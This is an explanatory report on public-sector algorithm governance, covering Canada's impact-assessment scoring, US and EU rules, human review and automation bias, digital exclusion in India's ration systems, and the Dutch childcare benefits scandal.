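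### Canada's questionnaire

Canada was among the first countries to make such assessments compulsory. The Directive took effect in April 2019 and gave federal departments a year to comply, according to AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that it covers about 97 institutions. It applies even to partly automated decisions, such as those where software only summarises a file for the officer who decides. The tax agency, national security systems and most systems from before April 2020 are exempt. So is software that only does a calculation or applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18. Officials might have tried to claim this last exemption for a scheme like Robodebt, because its central step was a division.

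The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the scoring:

1. Officials answer 65 questions about risks, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77.
2. They add up the risk points. If the precautions earn at least 80% of their maximum, they deduct 15% from the risk points.
3. They turn the result into a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high) and anything above that is Level IV (very high).
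4. They publish the results and carry out the duties for that level.

The deduction can change a system's level. A system with 50 risk points scores 30%, which is Level II, but enough precautions lower the score to 25%, which is Level I. Officials who don't know an answer must choose the option with the fewest points, so ignorance about a system can also lower its score.

These were the main duties in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

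| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice to people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
| Explanation | General, online | With each refusal | With each refusal | With each refusal |
| Human makes the final decision | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
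| Staff training | None | Documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with checks |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of department | Treasury Board |

At every level, departments must also test for bias, take legal advice and tell people how to challenge a decision. But the Directive allows a Level II system to refuse someone a benefit without any official looking at the case.

### An unemployment benefit model

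Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give an example of the scoring. When new information about a past job arrives, officials may have to recalculate a person's Employment Insurance, the Canadian unemployment benefit. This happens about 300,000 times a year, and happened more than 1.7 million times a year during the pandemic. The department trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Officials could then close the "no change" claims and concentrate on the others.

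The department used an older form with a maximum of 126 risk points. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes this form.

| Area | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | 27 |
| System | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 |
| Decision | 1 | 7 |
| Impact | 9 | 42 |
| Data | 18 | 44 |
| **Total** | **30** | **126** |

The precautions scored 29 of 46 points, too few for a deduction, so the total remained 24%, or Level I. At that level, the department did not have to get an expert review or notify claimants.

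Three more points would have put the system at Level II. The department answered that the stakes were not very high, that people claiming unemployment benefit were not particularly vulnerable, and that a random forest would not be hard to explain. A "yes" about the stakes was worth 4 points in the immigration department's (IRCC's) assessment of a work-permit system (*Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, 2023). "No" is defensible for small corrections to old claims, but the department that wanted the system made the judgement that kept it at the lowest level.

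Most of the 30 points came from the data section, where using several data sources and connecting to other computer systems earned 4 points each, while the effects on people's rights, health and finances earned 1 point each. The score therefore depends heavily on how complicated the data is, which is a poor measure of how badly a mistake would hurt someone.

The department says the worst case is that the model marks a claim as unchanged when the person is owed more. It said the model was 90% accurate at identifying unchanged claims, but didn't explain how it calculated this. If one in ten of the claims marked "no change" is wrong, closing 100,000 of them would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit. Officials do random spot checks and recalculate a claim if the claimant asks, but claimants have little reason to ask if nobody has told them about the model.

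### How fully departments comply

The immigration department seems to follow the Directive most consistently. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine models that automate part of a decision. Eight have a completed assessment, and the ninth predates the requirement.

Canada's immigration department has published far more impact assessments than other federal departments. Its reply to Parliament, *CIMM* (IRCC, 2023), lists seven, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the department's systems account for nearly half of all published assessments. If both figures describe roughly the same period, the whole federal government had published only about 15 to 20. That looks low for 97 institutions, but there is no public count of the systems that needed an assessment. Canada's AI register lists 409 systems, but it does not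 provide that count. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of them are for internal use, and many of those make no decisions about anybody. *SCITUS* (2026) gives 24 June 2026 as the compliance deadline for existing systems, so the number of published assessments may have grown.

A published assessment can still lack detail. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad and to approve the eligibility of routine ones. The expert review it published dates from 2018, before the Directive existed. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page for the system, the review does not cover everything the Directive requires. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found that only nine of the 65 risk questions in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment asked for a long written answer.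 The department rated the system Level II overall but expected "little to no impact" on people's rights, because the software cannot refuse anyone.

Das and colleagues compared this assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit. Some were guessing how much money they needed in the bank, and others watched the official processing time rise from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused visas wanted their support, but worried that another refusal could harm their future chances. For these people the impact was large. However, the posts come from people who chose to write about their cases, and they don't show that the software caused any refusal or delay. The software may well have shortened the wait for many. The posts are better evidence of a gap in the assessment, which covered only one step of the process although applicants are affected by all of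 them.

Impact assessments had similar problems long before AI. *Impact assessment in governments*, a Scottish Government review of research on regulatory, health and environmental assessments, found that officials often start them late and do the minimum. Canadian officials told the World Privacy Forum that assessments improved when lawyers and subject experts worked on them with IT staff.

### The American and European versions

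In the United States, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, replacing a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. It has no points or levels. A system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions about federal benefits. For each such system, an agency must:

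- test it before use and complete an impact assessment
- monitor it and train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and a way to appeal
- consult users and the public

Agencies had until April 2026 to do this or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots can be exempt.

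Canadian departments have to publish their assessments, but American agencies do not, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether they comply. The main public record is the federal AI inventory, which agencies have left far from complete. Under the 2024 rules, the budget office gave agencies extra time to comply for most of the systems they had identified as affecting rights or safety.

The European Union's AI Act requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems, such as those that help decide on benefits or asylum, would affect fundamental rights before using them. The assessment must describe how the body will use the system and how often, who may be harmed and how, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. The body must send the results to a regulator and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

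These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives agencies time to practise. Dutch public bodies had already piloted a similar assessment, and the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended sharing the work when several municipalities use the same algorithm. The delay also lets agencies introduce systems without the assessment for more than a year.

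### What makes human review real

An official who has to approve 200 risk scores in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), requires review to be "timely, meaningful, and competent" and more than a token gesture. In practice, the official needs enough time, information that the software lacks, the authority to change the result and the freedom to disagree with it.

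Review time is the easiest to calculate. The fraud model in the earlier example flagged 6,500 of 100,000 claims. At 20 minutes per claim, checking them takes about 2,170 hours, more than a year's work for one person. At two minutes per claim, it takes about 217 hours, but two minutes is barely long enough to open a file.

Extra time does not help an official who sees only the same misleading data the software used. South Africa's grant appeals failed because they repeated the same bank check. The Dutch data protection authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use, as Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports.

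Officials who are allowed to overrule software may not feel free to do so. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the group but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They had little time, and some feared trouble with their supervisors. A low rate of changes could also mean that the software was usually right, so an agency has to check a sample of the unchanged cases to find out.

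Some agencies try to protect officials' judgement by hiding the software's output. Canadian visa officers do not see the triage system's analysis, according to Das and colleagues. For work permits, however, IRCC gives officers a spreadsheet that includes the triage result and trains them not to be swayed by it. Hiding the result is probably the more reliable way to keep a second opinion independent. But an official who never sees the output cannot notice when it is wrong, so somebody else has to check the system. In its checklist, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) sensibly asks for more formal oversight where the risk is higher.

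### When a score is already the decision

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people's rights can depend on whether a human is involved in a decision, because Article 22 restricts only decisions "based solely on automated processing".

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company, which had given a poor score to someone whom a bank then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The judges rejected this argument for cases in which the bank "draws strongly" on the score. In this case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges reasoned that accepting SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, because Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA and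 the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The same reasoning should apply if a central fraud unit scores claimants and a benefits office rejects almost everyone with a high score. But the court set no percentage, and frequent agreement does not by itself show that officials defer to the scores, since they may have investigated the cases and found the scores were right. An agency that wants to rely on its reviewers therefore needs records of what they looked at as well as what they decided.

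According to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025), the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. The explanation must include the system's role.

Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Its version of Article 22 allowed solely automated decisions with significant effects only in limited circumstances, such as where the law authorised them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits them more generally, if people can learn about the decision, respond to it, ask for human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The 2025 act may change less for public bodies than for companies, since a 1998 act already allowed computers to make social security decisions.

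Even the looser rules do not apply to a decision if a human was meaningfully involved in it, so the definition of "meaningful" is crucial. The data protection regulator published draft guidance in March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. Ministers can also define the term in secondary legislation, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*. A weak definition would let agencies avoid the safeguards by adding a quick human check.

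### Experiments on deference

People may trust software too much, a tendency called automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants made staffing decisions about teachers using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that conflicted with the prediction.

In the first experiment, 605 people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants followed a negative prediction more readily if it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. In the third, 1,345 civil servants showed neither a preference for the algorithm nor this stereotype effect. Shortly before that experiment, a scandal had revealed that Dutch authorities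 wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between civil servants and the public.

These results are evidence against the idea that officials blindly follow computers. They are less reassuring about fairness, because a reviewer who questions some flags but accepts those that fit a prejudice can make a system more discriminatory.

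In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Some said in interviews that they put their employer's interests first.

In 2025, Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's labels. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to let wrong labels through, while people who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes. Labelling is simpler than deciding a benefit claim, but many agencies create a similar incentive to agree by requiring officials to justify an override in writing but letting them accept the AI's output with one click.

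### Whether review makes faulty systems acceptable

In 2022 the legal and technology scholar Ben Green published a survey of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some banned fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the software, and others required meaningful human involvement. Green argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising faulty systems. A government can answer criticism of a model by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and then blame that official when something goes wrong.

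Defenders of human review reply that officials catch unusual cases. An official could see that a deposit paid for a funeral, or phone a parent who seems to have left the country. Good evidence for this comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault gave staff some wrong child-welfare risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation if the score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had information from the person who had reported the family.

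Even good reviewers cannot correct all of a model's errors. Of the 6,500 flagged claims in the earlier example, 4,900 were correct. Suppose officials clear 60% of those and mistakenly clear 10% of the 1,600 wrong ones. They spare 2,940 honest claimants, which is a large benefit. But most of the people still under suspicion are honest: 1,960, compared with 1,440 whose claims were wrong. Officials also never see the 400 wrong claims that the model missed.

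Discrimination is even harder to catch by reviewing cases individually. If a model flags foreign nationals twice as often as citizens, each flag may look reasonable on its own, and the pattern appears only when somebody counts them. Green's objection is therefore convincing where governments use individual review to excuse a biased or inaccurate model, but it does not justify removing the reviewer.

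Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned human review works, and win public approval before starting. A trial on real cases, like Amsterdam's pilot of a welfare fraud model, can provide some of this evidence. The proposal would slow useful systems as well as bad ones, so it makes more sense for fraud scores than for software that sorts post.

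### National policy and local councils

Many of the officials who are supposed to provide this oversight work for local authorities with little money or technical staff. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 British policymakers, practitioners and specialists in mid-2025, focusing on services for children with special educational needs and disabilities. Councils run most of these services, while central government writes most of the guidance on AI.

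Under national guidance, officials should not put personal data into public chatbots, but interviewees said council staff did, sometimes including sensitive case notes. One said more than a thousand users a month visited ChatGPT from a council's network. Another described the council's AI policy as full of jargon and "buried somewhere". Only 2% of local public-sector staff had a background in digital technology or data, compared with 6% across the whole public sector.

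The interviewees also described a "liability mismatch", in which the people formally responsible for overseeing AI often lacked the authority or skills to do it. For example, a council's responsible officer may be unable to make a large supplier change its product. Councils must assess risks to data protection and equality, but one interviewee said best practice was "only for councils with a certain amount of capacity".

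In one near miss, a social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary described something completely different. If she hadn't read it, the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan. She caught the error because she knew the case and took the time to read the summary. A colleague covering for her might have missed it.

The researchers recruited some of the 17 interviewees through their own contacts, so the study cannot show how common these problems are. It does identify a difficulty with the Canadian, American and European rules, which all rely on an agency knowing that it is about to introduce a system. A council worker can open a chatbot in a browser without telling anyone, and several interviewees thought councils made this more likely by taking too long to approve safe tools. For low-risk uses, a short assessment and a clear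 list of what staff may enter into which tool would probably protect more children than a thorough assessment completed a year late.

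## Inclusivity: who can use a digital service and who is shut out

A digital service is inclusive if everyone entitled to it can obtain it in practice. Inclusivity therefore also concerns people who never manage to apply, while impact assessments and human reviewers mostly deal with people whose cases reach the agency. Equal treatment is a separate matter of how an agency handles people once they are in the system. A benefits website can apply the same rules to every completed form and still exclude a widow who has no phone. An agency can also make applying easy for everyone and then discriminate through its risk scores.

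### Administrative burden

Researchers call the difficulty of dealing with the state "administrative burden". Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, divide it into three kinds of cost:

- **Learning costs:** finding out that a benefit exists and what it requires.
- **Compliance costs:** the time and effort that forms and documents take.
- **Psychological costs:** emotional responses to dealing with the state, such as stress and shame.

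These costs keep many people from money they are entitled to. In the United States, roughly 30% to 80% of eligible people receive targeted benefits, compared with almost 100% for Social Security, according to Health Affairs (2020). Paperwork can't explain the whole gap, because nearly every worker expects a pension and few people are ashamed to claim one. Food aid provides better evidence of the effect of paperwork. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) cites several studies in which more people took part after states simplified applications and required proof of eligibility less often. It also cites a finding that 27% of people who were probably eligible but did not take part named stigma as a barrier, which a shorter form does little to remove.

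Online services reduce the burden of dealing with government for many people. In South Africa, online tax filing has cut queues and travel, and the tax service files returns automatically for people who earn less than R500,000 a year, as Baloyi, Meyer and Rossouw (2026) note in *A conceptual framework for ethical emerging digital technologies*. But someone with three casual jobs and no payslips may struggle with a form that suits an employee with one salary. In *From Design To Distress*, a study of online applications for financial assistance in Norway, Heggertveit and Hofmann (2026) found that burdens came from the design of the service and the routines of the offices behind it, as well as from applicants' weak digital skills.

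Computer courses can therefore solve only part of the problem. *Improving digital inclusion in e-government services in the European Union* (2026) reviewed 76 articles and found that most recommendations were about educating citizens, but few studies had examined whether such efforts work.

Averages can hide the people who lose out. If an online form saves nine applicants an hour each and takes a tenth applicant six hours longer, the average time falls by 18 minutes, but the tenth may give up. Herd and Moynihan's *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality* describes a similar pattern across American social programmes over the past 30 years, in which the average burden fell while inequality in who bears it grew.

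### People offline or without a digital identity

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated in November 2025 that 2.2 billion people, about a quarter of the world's population, were offline. In high-income countries 94% of people used the internet, compared with 23% in low-income ones. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity and that around 3 billion lack a digital identity they could use for official business online.

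Even these figures understate the problem for public services, because someone who sends messages on a shared phone counts as online but may be unable to upload a tenancy agreement. The Digital Poverty Alliance, a British charity, surveyed more than 2,000 people in the UK about services such as Universal Credit and driving licences. Public Sector Executive's *Digital government services still out of reach for many, new report finds* reports that a significant number of respondents depended heavily on outside help. *Digitisation risks shutting citizens out of essential government services* (2026) names the IT company Cognizant as the commissioner of the research, which is relevant to weighing the findings because Cognizant sells digital services.

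### Fingerprints and food rations in Jharkhand

The best evidence on how an identity check affects access comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. Indian families with a ration card can buy subsidised grain from licensed dealers. Some dealers steal part of the grain, record it as sold to cardholders and sell it on the open market. In 2016 Jharkhand began requiring a household member to prove their identity at the shop, normally with a fingerprint that a machine checked against Aadhaar, India's national identity system. The check worked only if the household had linked an Aadhaar number to its ration card.

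For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) worked with the state to introduce the check in random order across 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. It began in 87 sub-districts in 2016 and in the other 45 the following year. The researchers compared the grain the government sent out with what households said they received, and counted the difference as theft or other loss.

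The check on its own did not reduce theft. The average household received about as much as before, with slightly more trouble. But for the about 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number beforehand, the value of rations fell by about 10%.

A fingerprint check proves that a customer came to the shop, but not how much grain they took home. A dealer who used to hand over 18 kilograms and record 20 could still do so. The check can stop a dealer from inventing customers, but that seems to have been a smaller part of the theft.

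In July 2017 the state began using the machines' sales records to decide how much grain to send each dealer. If a dealer had received 10,000 kilograms and recorded sales of 8,000, the state assumed that 2,000 were still in the shop and sent 2,000 less the next time. A dealer who had already sold those 2,000 kilograms illegally did not have enough for the next month's customers. Theft fell sharply, but families also received less. The cuts were deeper where the machines had been running longer, because more missing grain had built up in the records. After complaints, the state suspended the deductions within months.

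During the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point. Muralidharan et al. attribute the harm mainly to how the state managed the change. That seems right for the deductions, since the state could have written off the old shortages and counted from zero.

Jean Drèze and colleagues objected in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* (Ideas for India) that summaries of the study wrongly suggested an experiment had shown that fingerprint checks cut theft. They are right that the evidence was not experimental, because theft fell only after the state changed its delivery rules everywhere, which left no unaffected group for comparison. The sudden fall still suggests that the new rules worked. Supporters of the checks can argue that fingerprints make sales records harder to fake, but the study did not test whether ordinary electronic records would have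 worked as well.

Linking errors continue in the state. IDR, an Indian development magazine, describes a 45-year-old farmer in Latehar district who did not know that his Aadhaar number had been linked to his wife's ration card. When he went to verify his identity, the dealer turned him away because his wife's name appeared twice on the card.

### Samagra Vedika in Telangana

Telangana, in southern India, used data matching to decide who should have a ration card. Officials traditionally visited applicants and checked their documents. From 2016 they also had to consult Samagra Vedika, a system from Posidex Technologies, and needed reasons and evidence to go against its result. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) describes how the system builds a profile of each person from as many as 30 government databases. Families cannot have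 a card if their income is above a set limit, if they own a four-wheeled vehicle or a shop, or if a member has a regular job.

The databases share no reliable identifier, so the system links records by scoring how closely they match. Amnesty International (2024) found that it appears to compare names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names. If the resulting profile breaks one of the rules, the system marks the family as ineligible.

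Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, lost her subsidised food this way. The system had confused her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. With help from a charity, she traced the car's real owner. Officials admitted the mistake but then refused her because of her family's income, which the investigation found was below the limit.

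From 2014 to 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards without notice, some of them before the system was introduced. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered officials to check in person all the cards cancelled since 2016, which numbered 1.9 million according to the Pulitzer Center, or 2.1 million according to Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*.

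By July 2022, 491,899 families had applied for a recheck. Officials had processed 205,734 of these applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The investigation treats this as a minimum error rate, but it covers only families who applied and whose cases officials had reached. Wrongly excluded families had more reason to apply, which would make 7.5% an overestimate for all cancelled cards. But some of them may never have heard of the recheck, and Bee's case shows that officials could refuse an eligible family again.

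The state defends the system by saying that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. An official who can refuse a card can indeed demand a bribe for it, but officials kept the final decision under the new system, so they could still do this. An official said in South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* that reporters had highlighted only one genuine applicant who was excluded. The reporters had confirmed three, and the recheck had approved thousands.

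Nobody outside the government has measured the system's accuracy. The state refused to release the source code because the company had rights over it. Amnesty International then planned to run invented records through EntityMatch, the general product the system is based on, but could not afford access.

Telangana said it would use a household survey for new ration cards in 2025 and planned local meetings where people could object to the list, according to Siasat's *Telangana govt to begin ration card distribution from March 1*. A survey can record that a family has no car, and neighbours at a meeting may also know this.

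### Weighing the two errors

Stricter checks usually stop more payments to people who are not entitled, but also exclude more people who are. Imagine a programme with 90,000 entitled households on its list and 10,000 that are not entitled. The government can run no check, a mild one or a strict one. Let *w* be the harm of excluding one entitled household, measured against the harm of paying one that is not entitled. Then

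total harm = *w* × entitled households excluded + unentitled households paid.

| Check | Entitled households excluded | Unentitled households paid | Harm if *w* = 1 | Harm if *w* = 3 | Harm if *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | **10,000** |
| Mild | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | **8,000** | 15,000 |
| Strict | 3,000 | 2,000 | **5,000** | 11,000 | 32,000 |

The strict check does the least harm if *w* is below 1.5, the mild check if *w* is between 1.5 and 5, and no check if *w* is above 5. The value of *w* is a moral judgement, so better statistics cannot settle the choice.

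Both errors may involve the same amount of money, so *w* would be 1 if only the amount mattered. Bee and her husband could buy up to 12 kilograms of rice a month at 1 rupee a kilogram instead of about 40, saving about 468 rupees. But that sum matters more to a poorer family. If its value is inversely proportional to income, and entitled households earn a quarter as much as the others, *w* is 4 and the mild check is best. Hunger or illness would justify a higher weight.

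Someone who regards food as a legal right may refuse to trade it for savings at all, but unchecked theft also takes food from people entitled to it, as it did in Jharkhand. The fingerprint check alone excluded people there without reducing theft, so it was a bad choice for anyone who gives exclusion any weight.

Governments can count wrongly excluded families as savings or as stopped fraud. In the example, the strict check removes 11,000 households, and the budget records them all as savings, including 3,000 entitled families (27%). Telangana's government initially presented all its cancellations as stopped fraud. Nationally, Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* reports 24.9 million ration cards deleted since 2020. The deletions had various causes, so the total doesn't show how much fraud India stopped or how many families it wrongly excluded.

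### Chatbots and language

A chatbot that works in someone's own language could greatly reduce the effort of finding out about government programmes. Jugalbandi, which Indian developers launched in 2023 with support from Microsoft, answers questions about these programmes over WhatsApp. A villager could send a voice message in Hindi, and the software would transcribe it, translate it into English, find an answer and reply in spoken Hindi. Early on it covered 10 of India's 22 officially recognised languages and 171 of roughly 20,000 programmes.

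Each step can introduce a mistake. If speech recognition, both translations and the search for an answer are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four are right only about 81% of the time. Newer models can do several of these steps at once, which helps, but they still perform unevenly across languages. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, GPT-5 answered about 90% of translated exam questions correctly in Hindi and Spanish, but only about 80% in Yoruba, a Nigerian language with tens of millions of speakers.

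A chatbot's performance on exam questions is a poor guide to how well it answers questions about benefits, where the right answer depends on local rules. There is very little published evidence on whether government chatbots help speakers of minority languages obtain what they are entitled to. An agency could test this by having fluent speakers ask the chatbot the same questions in each language, checking the answers against the rules, and comparing how many people complete a claim in each language.

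### Automatic payment, offline routes and personal help

Automatic payment means people don't have to apply for a benefit. *Administrative burdens in the time of Covid-19* (Herd and Moynihan, 2020) argues that governments should take on burdens that now fall on individuals, and cites Social Security as a model. The US government records people's earnings throughout their working lives, so they don't have to prove them later, though they still have to claim their pension. Austria has gone further since 2015, using civil register data to pay family allowance without an application after most births in the country.

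Granting benefits automatically works well for a birth, which the state records anyway, but poorly for a benefit that depends on last week's earnings. It also requires linking records, which creates risks to privacy and accuracy. Eurofound's *Europe’s digital welfare revolution* warns of a two-tier system, because streamlined registration in some countries leaves out children born abroad and workers without standard contracts. Governments therefore still need an ordinary application for people their data misses. They can also treat wrongly making a payment and wrongly stopping one as different errors, by paying automatically when records show that someone qualifies but asking the person before stopping a payment.

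Offline routes help people who cannot use a website. *The accidental caseworker* notes that several countries require people to apply online for some services. In 2022 France's highest administrative court ruled that the government could require online applications for residence permits only if it helped people who struggled with them and provided an alternative for those who still could not apply. In South Africa, the High Court struck down online-only applications for the relief grant. But a legal right to a paper form helps little if the form takes three months to process and the online version takes a week. Agencies should publish waiting times and refusal rates for both routes.

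Personal help is often the most practical remedy. France has about 2,800 local offices where staff help people deal with several public bodies in one place. Elsewhere, relatives and charities provide much of the help, and people may have to give them passwords and private documents. AI agents that fill in applications may eventually do some of this work.

Helpers also need someone in government who can correct a mistake. SQ Masood, the activist who brought the Telangana case, said people used to get answers from local officials, who now "just don't know" why the system has excluded someone. Bee's helpers found out who owned the car, but only an official could restore her card.

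## Value alignment: whose aims a system serves

In government, value alignment is the match between what officials and developers build a system to achieve and what citizens want from the service and the law requires of it. It differs from accuracy because equally accurate predictions can serve opposite aims. If a model predicted perfectly which parents would make a mistake on a benefit form, one office could use it to phone those parents and help them, while another could wait for the mistake and demand the money back.

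Citizens also disagree about what they want. Taxpayers want the state to catch fraud, claimants want their money on time, and ministers may want savings. The law settles some of these conflicts, for example by banning discrimination, but leaves many to whoever designs the system.

### How values enter a model

Developers have to choose what the model predicts. A benefits office that wants to find fraud usually has few proven cases, so it may train the model on all incorrect applications instead. The model then gives high scores to parents who miscounted their childcare hours as well as to those who forged invoices. If the office counts only overpayments as errors, the model will not identify families who claim too little.

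Choosing which facts the model may use, called features, also involves values. Leaving out nationality may not stop the model from treating nationalities differently, because language or postcode may be correlated with it. An office might also reject a feature that predicts mistakes well, such as irregular wages. If people with irregular wages make more mistakes because the rules for them are more complicated, checking them more often adds to a burden that the state created.

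The office must also set a threshold, the score above which it investigates. Let *q* be the probability that an application is incorrect, and *k* the harm of investigating an honest applicant, measured against the harm of missing an incorrect application. Ignoring the application has an expected harm of *q*, and investigating it has an expected harm of *k*(1 − *q*). Investigating therefore does less harm if

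*q* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If investigating an honest applicant is as bad as missing a dishonest one, the threshold should be 50%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold should be 80%, and if it is a quarter as bad, 20%. An office that picks a threshold is therefore deciding how much each error matters, even if it never discusses harm.

LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* describes a 2026 study in which Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi examined SISFOH, the system Peru uses to assess household poverty and decide who is eligible for social support. Officials have to translate poverty into data before software can classify anyone. Cordella and Gualdi argue that the resulting categories reshape how the government defines the problem, whom it considers deserving and how it justifies its decisions. For example, if a poverty score relies on housing and possessions, a family that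 lost its income last month but still owns a fridge may not count as poor. Officials who plan from such scores may then stop noticing sudden poverty.

Means tests done on paper also reduce poverty to a few categories, so this effect is not unique to AI, and a single case study cannot show how much software adds to it. Either way, the study is right that governments can use AI but should keep such systems open to scrutiny, revision and democratic challenge.

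### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance, often before it has checked the claim, and recovers overpayments later. This helps parents but also makes fraud easier. From 2011, politicians pushed the office to concentrate on fraud, and the pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

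In 2013 the office began using a risk model to choose which applications to check. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority, describes how it worked:

1. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications.
2. The model compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare.
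3. It gave the application a risk score from 0 to 1.
4. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores by hand, without knowing which indicators had raised them.
5. The check could delay payment, and officials usually asked the parent for documents.

The tax office said officials in principle checked every application that scored above 0.8, then those with the highest scores below that. If the scores were true probabilities, a threshold of 0.8 would mean the office thought investigating an honest parent was four times as bad as missing an error. But the number of checks also depended on how many staff were free, which is unrelated to the harm either mistake causes.

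One indicator raised the score of applicants who were not Dutch citizens. Documents confirm that the tax office used this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the office said it had used it since 2013. The model counted dual nationals with Dutch citizenship as Dutch, although press reports often say it penalised dual nationality. However, the office kept data on dual nationality that it did not need, and staff looked up nationalities when they investigated organised fraud.

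Nationality is somewhat relevant to the benefit, because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it treated being foreign as a warning sign. The data protection authority found this discriminatory, and also unlawful because a less intrusive method was available. The tax office dropped the nationality indicator when retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. That procedure would not have removed the indicator if it had still helped. The authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for misusing nationality data (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

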